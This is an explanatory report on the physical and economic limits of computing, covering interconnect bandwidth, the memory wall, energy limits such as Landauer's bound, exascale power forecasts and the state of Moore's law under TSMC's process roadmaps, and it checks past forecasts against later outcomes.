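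Optical links avoid the limit because the loss in a glass fibre hardly depends on how fast the light flickers. Miller and Ozaktas considered a fibre 15 kilometres long and an eighth of a millimetre thick, which could easily carry 100 million bits a second. A simple electrical cable of the same size would carry less than one bit every ten seconds.

In AI data centres, optical fibre connects racks of machines, while copper still connects the processors within a rack in systems such as Nvidia's NVL72. The formula helps explain why copper has lasted there. Shortening the cabinet's cables from 10 metres to 1 metre raises their capacity a hundredfold, to 100 terabits a second, and equalisation can raise it another hundredfold. The 1997 limit has therefore held for plain pulses on long cables, but engineers have bypassed it with signal processing, shorter cables and optical fibre.

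Light does less to reduce delay, because signals on good electrical lines already travel at about half the speed of light in a vacuum, and light in a fibre travels at only about two-thirds. According to *AI+HW 2035* (2026), the delay, capacity and coordination of links become the dominant factors when a model runs across many chips. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that network delay was a critical bottleneck for generating text quickly.

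### The memory wall

Computers keep most of their working data in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which is cheap and dense but slow compared with a processor. Processors therefore store copies of recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip itself. If a share p of requests find their data in the cache, the average time for a request is

t(average) = p × t(cache) + (1 − p) × t(DRAM)

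Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, used this formula to ask what would happen if processors kept improving faster than DRAM. They assumed that reading the cache takes one processor cycle and that 1 percent of requests miss it. Even a perfect cache misses the first time a program requests each piece of data. Reading from DRAM took four cycles at the start. With processors improving by 80 percent a year and DRAM by 7 percent, that number would grow by a factor of 1.68 each year (1.80/1.07).

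| Year | Cycles for a trip to DRAM | Average cycles per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 2000 | 53 | 1.52 |
| 2005 | about 730 | 8.25 |
| 2010 | about 9,800 | 98.8 |

At least one instruction in five uses memory. If the average memory request takes more than five cycles, the processor finishes its other instructions and has to wait, so a faster processor would not finish the program any sooner. Wulf and McKee called this point the memory wall and predicted that computers would reach it in less than a decade. They also noted that every earlier forecast of an end to faster computers had failed because of an unstated assumption, and said their own was "probably wrong too".

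In December 2008, HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* reported that reaching DRAM took roughly 100 times as long as reaching the cache. Wulf and McKee's growth rates give a ratio of about 3,500 for that year. At a ratio of 100 and their 1 percent miss rate, the average request takes about two cycles, well short of the wall.

Most of the error came from the assumed growth rate for processors. With Hennessy and Patterson's figures for single-core performance (50 percent a year until 2003 and 23 percent after that), the same calculation gives a ratio of about 120 for 2008, close to what HPCwire reported. Slower growth in processor performance, rather than better memory, postponed the memory wall.

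The computer scientist Anton Ertl made a different objection in *The Memory Wall Fallacy*. The number of first-time fetches depends on how much data a program uses, not on how many instructions it runs. A program that works on the same data for an hour makes all its first-time fetches early, so its miss rate falls as it runs. Caches can also reduce misses by fetching larger blocks. Intel's 486 fetched 16 bytes at a time, and the Pentium 4's second-level cache fetched 128. Programmers can help reduce misses by rearranging calculations to reuse data while it is still in the cache.

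Ertl accepted that the gap between processor and memory speeds was widening and that this would slow some programs. HPCwire wrote in 2008 that the memory wall was a bigger and more immediate problem for supercomputers than for other computers, because their programs demand so much data. Wulf and McKee's forecast failed for computers in general but was more accurate for some of the most demanding work.

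### Feeding AI chips

A long memory delay matters less to a parallel processor, because a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can work on one task while it waits for the data for another. But it needs much more bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers per second. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, found that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware had grown about 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold. DRAM bandwidth thus grew by about 26 percent a year, much faster than the 7 percent that Wulf and McKee had assumed for DRAM speed, but still fell behind arithmetic by a factor of 600.

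How much memory speed limits a chip depends on how many operations the chip performs on each byte it fetches. Suppose a chip can perform 2,000 trillion operations a second and read 4 trillion bytes a second, so it must perform 500 operations per byte to stay busy. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. If each weight takes one byte and the chip serves a single user, it performs two operations per byte, a multiplication and an addition, so its arithmetic units are busy 0.4 percent of the time.

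Gholami and colleagues measured this effect by running two language models of similar size on an Intel processor. BERT processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 generates text one token at a time. The two needed about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length because it had to fetch far more data.

Serving many users together helps because the chip can use each weight it fetches for all of them. With 250 users, the chip in the example would perform 500 operations per byte. However, each user's conversation has its own record, which the chip must read for that user alone. Unlike writing an answer, reading a prompt involves processing many tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. Some operators therefore run the two stages on separate groups of chips, as *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) describes.

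Developers also store weights with fewer bits, which reduces the data the chip has to fetch. In training, they can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Gholami and colleagues report that this can cut memory use up to fivefold with 20 percent more arithmetic. Recalculating results is a way to trade computation for storage, and Wulf and McKee had asked in 1995 whether anyone had new ideas for doing so.

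The main change in hardware was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips and places the stack right beside the processor. The short distance allows a very large number of connections. Stacking chips was one of the routes the 2001 roadmap had hoped for, although HBM stacks memory rather than logic. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the memory bandwidth of graphics processors now rises two- to threefold each generation, but the delay in reaching memory has not improved.

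Recent figures suggest that memory bandwidth is no longer falling behind computing capacity at the old rate. In 2026, Epoch AI put the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes a second, growing 4.1-fold a year. It estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. On the 20-year trend, computing capacity would have outgrown bandwidth by a factor of nearly two every two years. Both totals grow partly because manufacturers sell more chips, but the growth rates can still be compared because largely the same chips supply both.

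In a November 2026 comparison, Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is based on an index that accounts for memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic. *Co-Fabric*, a September 2026 paper on connecting AI processors, still describes memory as the primary limit on large AI systems and its bandwidth as growing far more slowly than arithmetic. Memory can remain the bottleneck even while it improves quickly, but the claim about bandwidth growth fits the past two decades better than the past few years.

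In Epoch AI's 2025 model of text generation, the speed at which a single user receives an answer rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling that speed would take eight times the bandwidth. Adding chips lets a company serve more users, but does much less to shorten one person's wait for a long chain of reasoning.

The memory wall is now largely a problem of cost. AI chips used more than 90 percent of the HBM produced in 2025, and prices jumped in early 2026 because supply could not keep up. Somala, also at Epoch AI, reported in May 2026 that HBM accounted for 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Companies that once worried mainly about the price of arithmetic now spend more on memory than on arithmetic, but they have kept buying AI chips.

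## How close is computing to its energy limits?

Fetching data uses energy as well as money. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15. Reading a single 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations. (Anson Ho, of Epoch AI, is not the Ho who studied wires.)

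Both figures are far above the physical minimum. Under the loosest bound, chips could become millions of times more efficient, but only if their basic design changes. With their present basic design, they could become about 200 times more efficient.

### Why erasing a bit costs energy

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information always produces heat. Kumar (2015), in *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law*, gives a short derivation based on entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in. A bit that might be either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves one. Entropy is k times the logarithm of the number of states, so the bit loses k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, that requires heat of

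E = kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at room temperature. One joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. According to Markov, an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

Cooling the chip does not lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. The minimum heat released is proportional to temperature, so at 4 kelvin it is 1/75 of what it is at 300. But a refrigerator then has to pump that heat up to room temperature, and even a perfect one needs (300 − 4)/4 = 74 units of work for every unit of heat. The total is 75 units, the same as without cooling.

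A switch that used only kT ln 2 of energy would also be useless, because heat would push an electron over its barrier about half the time, leaving the stored bit random. The chance of such an error falls exponentially with barrier height, just as leakage does, so reducing it to one in 10¹⁵ takes a barrier of about 35kT, or 50 times the Landauer limit.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computing as such. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three combinations, and the information about which one is lost. A reversible computer keeps enough information to recover the inputs of every step. When it finishes, it can copy the answer and run the calculation backwards, which clears its memory without erasing information. In principle, it could use less than kT ln 2 per operation.

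The circuits would also have to stop wasting charge. An ordinary circuit charges a wire abruptly and later drains it to ground, which turns the stored energy into heat. Adiabatic circuits change the voltage gradually and return most of the charge to the supply. If they take ten times as long, they lose roughly a tenth as much energy. The National Academies appendix called such energy recycling practical for a limited range of applications in the 1990s. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu left it out of their estimate because chips would need a substantial redesign to handle differences in signal delay.

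Markov was sceptical of reversible computing. Some superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin do use less than the Landauer energy, but they apparently fail to scale to large sizes. Ordinary chips would gain little from reversible logic, because wires and repeaters use 30 to 60 percent of a chip's energy. Even if everything else used no energy, efficiency would improve only 1.7- to 3.3-fold, unless the wires recycled their charge too.

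### How far away are today's chips?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, converts the Landauer limit into a limit on arithmetic. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI systems mostly perform. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives back 8, so it loses 8. Forethought allowed a little more for intermediate steps and rounded this to 10 erasures per operation:

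3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

Forethought estimated that current chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Their efficiency could improve by a factor of 3 million before reaching the energy limit.

The current figure of 10¹³ operations per joule is about right, though slightly high. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) describes the LX2, the processor in LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that became the world's fastest in June 2026. The LX2 performs a quoted 60.3 trillion operations a second on 690 watts, or 8.7 × 10¹⁰ per joule. That is less than a hundredth of 10¹³, but these are 64-bit operations. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, because a simple multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. By that rule, an 8-bit operation takes 1/64 as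 much energy as a 64-bit one, which gives 5.6 × 10¹² operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, and the same rule gives almost the same 8-bit figure. With either chip, the gap is 6.7 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5.

The assumption of 10 erasures matters much more. An ordinary multiplier overwrites the output of every gate with each new calculation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 4-bit design with 16 AND gates and 12 small two-output adders, which makes 40 bits to overwrite. An 8-bit version has about four times as many. Getting down to 10 would take reversible logic for nearly all the intermediate steps, although Forethought presents its figure as a limit for non-reversible computing. Reliable switching then raises the energy needed by another factor of about 50.

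| Assumptions | 8-bit FLOP per joule | Room above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures per operation, each at kT ln 2 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3,000,000-fold |
| 160 erasures per operation, each at kT ln 2 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 200,000-fold |
| 160 erasures per operation, each at 50 times kT ln 2 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4,000-fold |
| Conventional chip, with its wires and control circuits | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120-fold |

The last row is the estimate by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, converted to 8 bits. Their own estimate of the remaining room for improvement is 207-fold, because they measured from the H100.

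### What limits a conventional chip

Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them. For one 4-bit operation,

E = N × (Q + cLV²)

where N is the number of transistors that switch, Q is the heat from each switch, c is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is the length of wire per switch and V is the supply voltage. They gave each quantity a range for the best chip that engineers might ever build. N runs from 30 to 3,000, for example, because a chip needs control circuits as well as multipliers. At the middle of all the ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

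Drawing values at random from the ranges many times gave an average (geometric mean) limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

The capacitance of wires is hard to reduce. It stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre in the industry's roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, and better insulators could reduce it at most about fourfold. Lowering the voltage would save more, because the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut that energy about twelvefold. In theory a circuit can work at 36 millivolts, but its transistors would then pass only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the lower voltage saved. In simulations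 of real circuits, the most efficient voltage is around 0.2 volts, and some researchers think practical chips need 0.5.

Leakage turned out to be a small part of processors' energy use. Roadmap projections from the early 2000s showed it overtaking switching as the main use of power by the end of that decade. But a 2014 study cited by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu found that leakage used less than 2 percent of a processor's energy, and fin-shaped transistors leak far less than flat ones.

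The 200-fold limit assumes digital chips that waste their charge, keep memory separate from logic, and use neither optical links nor carbon nanotubes. It is also easy to misquote. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues among its sources and argues that progress is stalling as conventional chips approach a floor of about 100 femtojoules (0.1 picojoules) per operation. Ho and colleagues' estimate is about thirty times lower, at 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation. A chip that performs 10¹³ operations per joule already uses 100 femtojoules for each, so it could not become more efficient if that were the floor.

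### Efficiency is improving more slowly

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s. *Sustainable Computing* (2022) reports that a later analysis put the doubling time since 2000 at 2.6 years, partly because voltages had stopped falling. Over a decade, the older rate gives an 83-fold improvement and the newer one a 14-fold improvement.

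Supercomputers kept up the slower pace for a while. The Green500 list ranks them by how many 64-bit operations they perform per joule. According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the best result rose from 4.5 billion in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, doubling about every two and a half years. Most of that gain came before mid-2022, when the best result was already 62.7 billion (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2022). Over the next four years it rose only 17 percent, to 73.3 billion in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026).

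This near-standstill partly reflects what chipmakers now build. *Ride the Wave*, an essay on scientific computing, describes high-precision hardware giving way to the lower precision that AI models use. For graphics processors doing 32-bit arithmetic, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years over the 15 years to 2023. Using shorter numbers brings an extra gain, which under the square rule is 16-fold for going from 16 bits to 4. Designers can't keep shortening numbers for long, because few bits are left to remove.

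If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, conventional chips will use up the 207-fold improvement around 2044. Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude would last until the 2080s. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) estimates that computing will reach the Landauer limit around 2050, but it assumes Koomey's original rate, which ended around 2000. Koomey objected that only people's cleverness restricts the trend, not physics, but this is wrong for computers that erase bits. Kumar expected chips to reach thermodynamic and quantum limits between 2045 and 2055, so that forecast is not yet due.

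### How much power would an exaflop need?

In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA asked Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, to lead a study of a future supercomputer that would perform 10¹⁸ operations a second (an exaflop) by 2015, using no more than 20 megawatts. The 2008 report called the technology trends of the time "insufficient" for reaching that scale within five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*.

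Kogge (2011), in *The Tops in Flops*, explained that arithmetic was a minor part of the energy problem. It took about 70 picojoules per operation, which engineers could probably reduce to 5 to 10. But each operation also involves moving almost 200 bits into and out of memory, often several times. With a conventional design, the total would be 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation, so an exaflop machine would need 1 to 10 gigawatts. Bill Dally, then at Stanford, therefore designed a machine from scratch, with 742 simple cores per chip running at 0.5 volts. It would still have needed 67 megawatts, and a later study estimated closer to 500 megawatts. Kogge concluded that a practical exaflop machine was unattainable by 2015 and "might not be possible anytime in the foreseeable future".

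Other estimates from the time ranged widely. *Green HPC* (2024) cites a 2011 projection of up to 100 megawatts, while *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* worked under two constraints, power of less than 20 megawatts and delivery in 2018.

In June 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the public TOP500 list to pass an exaflop. It reached 1.102 exaflops in the list's test while drawing 21.1 megawatts, or about 19 megawatts per exaflop. (Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World* gives its peak consumption as 29 megawatts.) El Capitan, a later American machine, uses about 16 megawatts per exaflop, based on the figures in insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025).

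Kogge's claim about 2015 therefore held. The remark about the foreseeable future had no date, so nobody can say whether it held, but Frontier arrived eleven years later and used less than a third of the power of Dally's design.

In *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, Kogge and Dally (2022) checked the projections from their own study. Summit, a 2018 supercomputer, performed 14.7 billion operations per joule, almost exactly what they had expected of the 67-megawatt design. A larger Summit could have reached an exaflop at about that power. But they had expected 2013 technology to reach that efficiency.

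They had correctly predicted that clock speeds would stay flat and that moving data would use most of the energy. They had not expected graphics processors with so many arithmetic units per core, or that engineers could cool 500-watt chips. They also pointed out that the original goal was a thousandfold increase in memory and bandwidth as well as arithmetic, and Frontier came nowhere near that.

Their next forecast is that a 1,000-exaflop machine, measured by the same 64-bit test, will not be feasible in 2036. The arithmetic alone would take 2 to 3 gigawatts. It is too early to check this forecast.

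### Will computers use up the world's electricity?

In 1999 the analyst Mark Mills, writing in Forbes with Peter Huber, projected that half of the US electric grid would power the digital economy within a decade. Markov reports that US data centres used 2.2 percent of the country's electricity in 2011. That figure leaves out home and office computers, but including them would bring the total nowhere near half.

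The Semiconductor Research Corporation and the Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2015 that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produces, unless its efficiency improved radically. The warning is hard to judge because 2040 has not arrived and efficiency may yet improve that much. Early measurements suggested that energy use was growing slowly. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that data centres had used about 1 percent of the world's electricity in 2018. Their consumption had risen only 6 percent since 2010, though they did more than six times as much computing.

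Sixfold growth in eight years is about 26 percent a year, and efficiency that doubles every 2.6 years improves by about 31 percent a year. Energy consumption stayed nearly flat because these rates were close. *Sustainable Computing* calls such estimates optimistic and warns against relying on efficiency, because people use computers more when greater efficiency makes them cheaper to run.

AI has broken that balance. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a news report on the November supercomputer ranking, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI chips now have the computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s. That many H100s at full power would use about 10 gigawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. The computing capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Even with efficiency doubling every 2.7 years, the power needed for each year's new chips would nearly double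 annually.

Computing still used a small share of the world's electricity when this growth began. In March 2025, Forethought put data centres at 1 to 1.5 percent and AI chips at 0.1 to 0.3 percent. But individual sites already used more power than supercomputer planners had considered reasonable. In 2011, Kogge called a machine that needed 1.5 gigawatts absurd. DARPA's limit of 20 megawatts was a budget, and AI companies have been willing to pay for much more. *Ride the Wave* reports that the largest AI-driven systems now need hundreds of megawatts.

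## Is Moore's law over?

Companies can build larger data centres as long as they are willing to pay for the power, but the computing they get per watt and per dollar still depends partly on how many transistors fit on a chip. For more than twenty years, some people in the industry have announced the end of Moore's two-year doubling and others have denied it, often while referring to a different quantity.

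### Who declared it dead, and what did they say?

In April 2005, on the law's fortieth anniversary, Moore said that transistors were approaching the size of atoms and that the industry had another 10 to 20 years before it reached a fundamental limit. The Chip Letter quotes a vaguer remark from the same year, in which Moore said he saw no end but could look only about a decade ahead.

The final ITRS, in 2016, forecast that cost would stop gates from shrinking in 2021. SemiWiki put the stopping point at about 10 nanometres and noted that the roadmap's contributors had become more pessimistic since 2013. MIT Technology Review wrote that Moore's law was "grinding to a halt", although the contributors still expected stacking to raise density.

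The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further early in 2017, writing in *The End of Moore's Law* that the law was "over after a solid fifty year run". A digital circuit only has to tell yes from no, which Brooks compared to checking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. You can halve the pile many times and still answer the question, but not once you are down to a single grain. Brooks thought chips were close to that limit, because a 5-nanometre feature is only about 20 silicon atoms wide.

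This argument treats the names of process nodes as lengths. According to an industry roadmap that The Chip Letter cites, "5 nm" chips would have 48 nanometres between neighbouring gates and 36 between neighbouring wires. At Brooks's four atoms per nanometre, 48 nanometres is about 190 atoms. Brooks had a stronger case when he rejected the claim that Moore's law had continued through multicore chips and graphics processors, because people who made that claim had switched from counting components to counting calculations per dollar.

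Mark Bohr of Intel joked that the end of Moore's law is always ten years away. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said "Moore's Law's dead". The same month Pat Gelsinger, the head of Intel, called it "alive and well". Huang was defending the prices of new graphics cards, and Gelsinger was trying to win customers for Intel's factories. Gelsinger later promised "2X every 2 years" on a slide, but within months he said doubling now took "closer to every 3 years".

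Paolo Gargini, who led the ITRS and then chaired its successor, forecast in 2020 that lithography would reach its limit around 2029. After that, he expected stacking to be the only way to increase density.

| Claim | What would happen | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 2005 | Transistors reach a fundamental limit near atomic size | 2015–2025 | Passed, but the doubling slowed |
| ITRS, 2016 | Gates stop shrinking because of cost | 2021 | Probably held, but bypassed |
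| Brooks, 2017 | Features become too small to halve | About 2021 | Passed |
| Gargini, 2020 | Printing finer patterns stops adding density | About 2029 | Not yet due |
| Huang, 2022 | "Dead", with no quantity | 2022 | Untestable |
| Gelsinger, 2023 | Doubling every two years continues | None | Withdrawn within months |

### How chips got denser without shorter gates

The gate takes up only part of the room that a transistor needs. Next to it there has to be space for insulation and for the metal contacts to the source and drain. Designers assemble most of a chip's logic from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation. The area of a cell is

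area = (number of gates × gate pitch) × (number of wires × wire pitch)

where the gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next and the wire pitch is the distance from one wire to the next. Take a cell three gates wide and six wires tall. At 48 and 36 nanometres, it measures 144 by 216 nanometres, or about 0.031 square micrometres. If engineers redesign the cell so that it needs only five wires, its height falls to 180 nanometres, and 20 percent more cells fit into the same area. Nobody has shortened a gate. Engineers can also reduce the gate pitch by making the insulation and contacts thinner.

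Chipmakers also have less reason to shorten gates than they used to. Shorter gates once allowed faster clocks, but heat now limits clock speeds. The 2023 edition of the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems*, the successor to the ITRS, therefore described shorter channels as no longer a "must do", in a passage quoted by The Chip Letter. In the same passage, it forecast that other features would keep shrinking for at least ten years.

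The ITRS contributors could therefore be right about gate lengths even though density kept rising. Their forecast is hard to check exactly because TSMC's announcements of its coming processes give speed, power and density but no gate lengths.

### What chipmakers plan to build next

TSMC's most advanced process in volume production is N2, its "2 nm" generation. TrendForce reported that volume production began in the last quarter of 2025. N2P is an improved version of N2. The names A16 and A14 refer to ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, but like the older names, they don't describe real lengths. Everything in this table is a plan, and the figures for gains come from TSMC or from press reports about its processes.

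| Process | Planned volume production | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| A16 | Around the end of 2026 | 8–10% faster or 15–20% less power than N2P, and 8–10% denser |
| A14 | 2028 | Up to 14% faster or 23% less power than N2P |
| N2U | 2028 | 3–4% faster or 8–10% less power than N2P, and 2–3% denser |
| A13 | 2029 | 6% less area than A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 with power wires on the back of the chip |

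TSMC (2026) announced the N2U, A13 and A12 processes in April. A16 is essentially N2P with the power wires moved to the back of the chip. Its density figure comes from 李's August report for Chinese financial news, *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产*.

Reports differed on when A16 would be ready. In April, TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) said volume production had slipped to 2027, but in May a TSMC vice president said it was on track for the second half of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. The most recent report, IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), dated 30 November, says TSMC expects volume production to begin around the end of the year and the first products to appear about a year later. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer.

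A14 is further along than its date suggests. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reported in late November that TSMC had released a nearly final design kit, which lets customers start designing chips for the process. TSMC usually advertises A14 as offering 10 to 15 percent more speed or 25 to 30 percent less power. The gains in the table look smaller because TSMC's usual figures compare A14 with the original N2, and N2P has already delivered part of the improvement.

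Samsung is also making "2 nm" chips and aims to introduce a "1.4 nm" process in 2029, according to 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*.

The longest public plan comes from imec, a Belgian research institute that develops chip technology with manufacturers. Its 2026 roadmap extends to a "0.3 nm" node in 2038 (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*). Since 0.3 nanometres is about the width of one silicon atom, it can't be the length of any part of a working transistor. Imec now gives cell size more weight as a measure of density. It expects stacked transistors to become viable at "0.7 nm". Stacking puts one transistor of each CMOS pair on top of the other instead of beside it. At best this halves the area of a cell, but chipmakers can do it only once unless they add more layers.

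### Transistors per area

In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei described A14 as a full generation beyond N2, with a chip density gain of "close to 20%". If the density of chips rises by a factor g in t years, it doubles every

t × ln 2 / ln g

years. N2 entered volume production in late 2025 and A14 should follow in 2028, so t is about 2.5 years. With g at 1.2, doubling takes about nine and a half years. At Moore's two-year pace, density would have risen 2.4-fold between N2 and A14 instead of 1.2-fold.

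The 20 percent is an average over logic, memory and other circuits. Logic alone does slightly better, and TSMC (2025) promised a gain of more than 20 percent for it when first announcing A14. But even a 40 percent gain would mean doubling only about every five years. By TSMC's own figures, transistor density is still increasing but no longer follows Moore's law. Gelsinger's estimate of three years was optimistic if it referred to density alone.

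The slowdown comes mostly from smaller density gains in each generation, and less from longer waits between generations. Each generation used to double the density. In 2017, Brooks put the interval between generations at a little over two years. By then Intel had postponed its "10 nm" generation from 2016 to 2017, and it missed the new date too. TSMC took a little over five years to go from N5, its "5 nm" process of 2020, through N3 to N2. The interval has lengthened from two years to between two and a half and three. If each generation still doubled the density, few people outside the industry would have noticed the longer wait.

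Chipmakers also have to commit much earlier. Wei said developing a process like A14, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, so TSMC has to work on several generations at once.

### Memory cells

Caches consist of SRAM (static random-access memory), which usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. The area of this cell has long served as a measure of progress because every company builds much the same circuit. Intel's 2004 cell measured 0.57 square micrometres, and by 2020 the cell in TSMC's N5 process measured about 0.021. The area therefore shrank 27-fold in 16 years, halving every 3.4 years on average.

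Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) reports that TSMC's memory cells have barely changed in size since N5, even as its logic improved. The area of a cell is still 0.021 square micrometres for N2, and the reported target for A14 is below 0.017, according to Design And Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028*. That would be a reduction of about 19 percent after eight years. At the earlier rate, the cell would have shrunk to a fifth of its size over the same period.

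One likely reason for the stall is that memory cells had little wasted space left to remove, even when Moore looked at them in 1975. Much of the recent gain in logic, by contrast, has come from rearranging standard cells, as in the example with five wires instead of six.

The stall in SRAM scaling limits how much the whole chip can shrink. If half of a chip's area is logic and half is SRAM, a new process that doubles logic density but leaves SRAM density unchanged shrinks the chip only to three-quarters of its former area. Designers must then either pay for more silicon or accept a smaller cache, which means more DRAM accesses.

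There is good evidence that the cell can shrink again. TSMC is due to present a paper at an engineering conference in mid-December that gives the area of the A14 cell as below 0.017 square micrometres and reports that yields are on target, according to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). Wei had said in July that yields on a 256-megabit test memory were already close to 90 percent. TSMC also expects A14 to store 48 megabits per square millimetre, 1.28 times as much as N2P. The smaller cell does not quite account for that increase, so the circuits around the cells must also be taking up less room. But A14 would be a single reduction after a long pause, and TSMC has not said whether the cell will keep shrinking.

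### Transistors per package

Chipmakers can also use more silicon. A lithography machine can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, an area known as one reticle, and this limits the size of an ordinary chip. TSMC gets around the limit by mounting several chips close together on a shared base with dense wiring. Its largest packages in production measure 5.5 reticles. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with room for about 10 large processor chips and 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. It plans a 40-reticle package for 2029.

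Going from 5.5 to 14 reticles in two years is a 2.5-fold increase, faster than Moore's law even if the transistors don't get denser. Finished processors show a similar trend. Brooks wrote in 2017 that microprocessors had 5 to 10 billion transistors, and AMD's largest server processor of 2026 has 203 billion. Counting from 10 billion, the number has doubled about every two years. The comparison is generous because Brooks was describing single pieces of silicon and AMD's processor combines several.

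These plans may be delayed. In April 2025, TSMC scheduled volume production of its wafer-sized system for 2027, and a year later it gave 2029 as the date for the 40-reticle version.

It is debatable whether a package of several chips counts toward Moore's law. In 1965, the year he proposed the law, Moore suggested that engineers might find it cheaper to build large systems out of smaller parts. But the law is also about cost. A package with 2.5 times as much silicon is more powerful but costs roughly 2.5 times as much, so the price per transistor doesn't fall.

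### Cost per transistor

Neither TSMC nor its rivals publish a cost per transistor, the quantity closest to what Moore originally described. A14 should be 1.2 times as dense as N2. If the share of working chips stays the same, the cost per transistor will fall only if an A14 wafer costs less than 1.2 times as much as an N2 wafer.

Mack's figures for the decade to 2015 imply that transistors became about 17 percent cheaper every year, or 37 percent over two and a half years. To continue that trend with a density gain of 20 percent, TSMC would have to sell A14 wafers for a quarter less than N2 wafers. Wafer prices are rising instead, and IT之家 reports that they may go up by as much as 20 percent in 2027. The cost per transistor is therefore almost certainly falling much more slowly than it did, and may have started to rise.

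Physics explains only part of the high price of wafers. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, so making the wafers cost it less than a third of what customers paid. Demand for AI chips is strong and buyers have few alternatives, so TSMC can charge well above its costs. Huang's remark fits the experience of a company that buys wafers, but it is weak evidence of what a transistor costs to make.

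### What it costs to continue

Keeping up the old pace required ever more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7 percent a year. The paper calculates an effective number of researchers by dividing the total research budgets of semiconductor companies by the wages of skilled workers.

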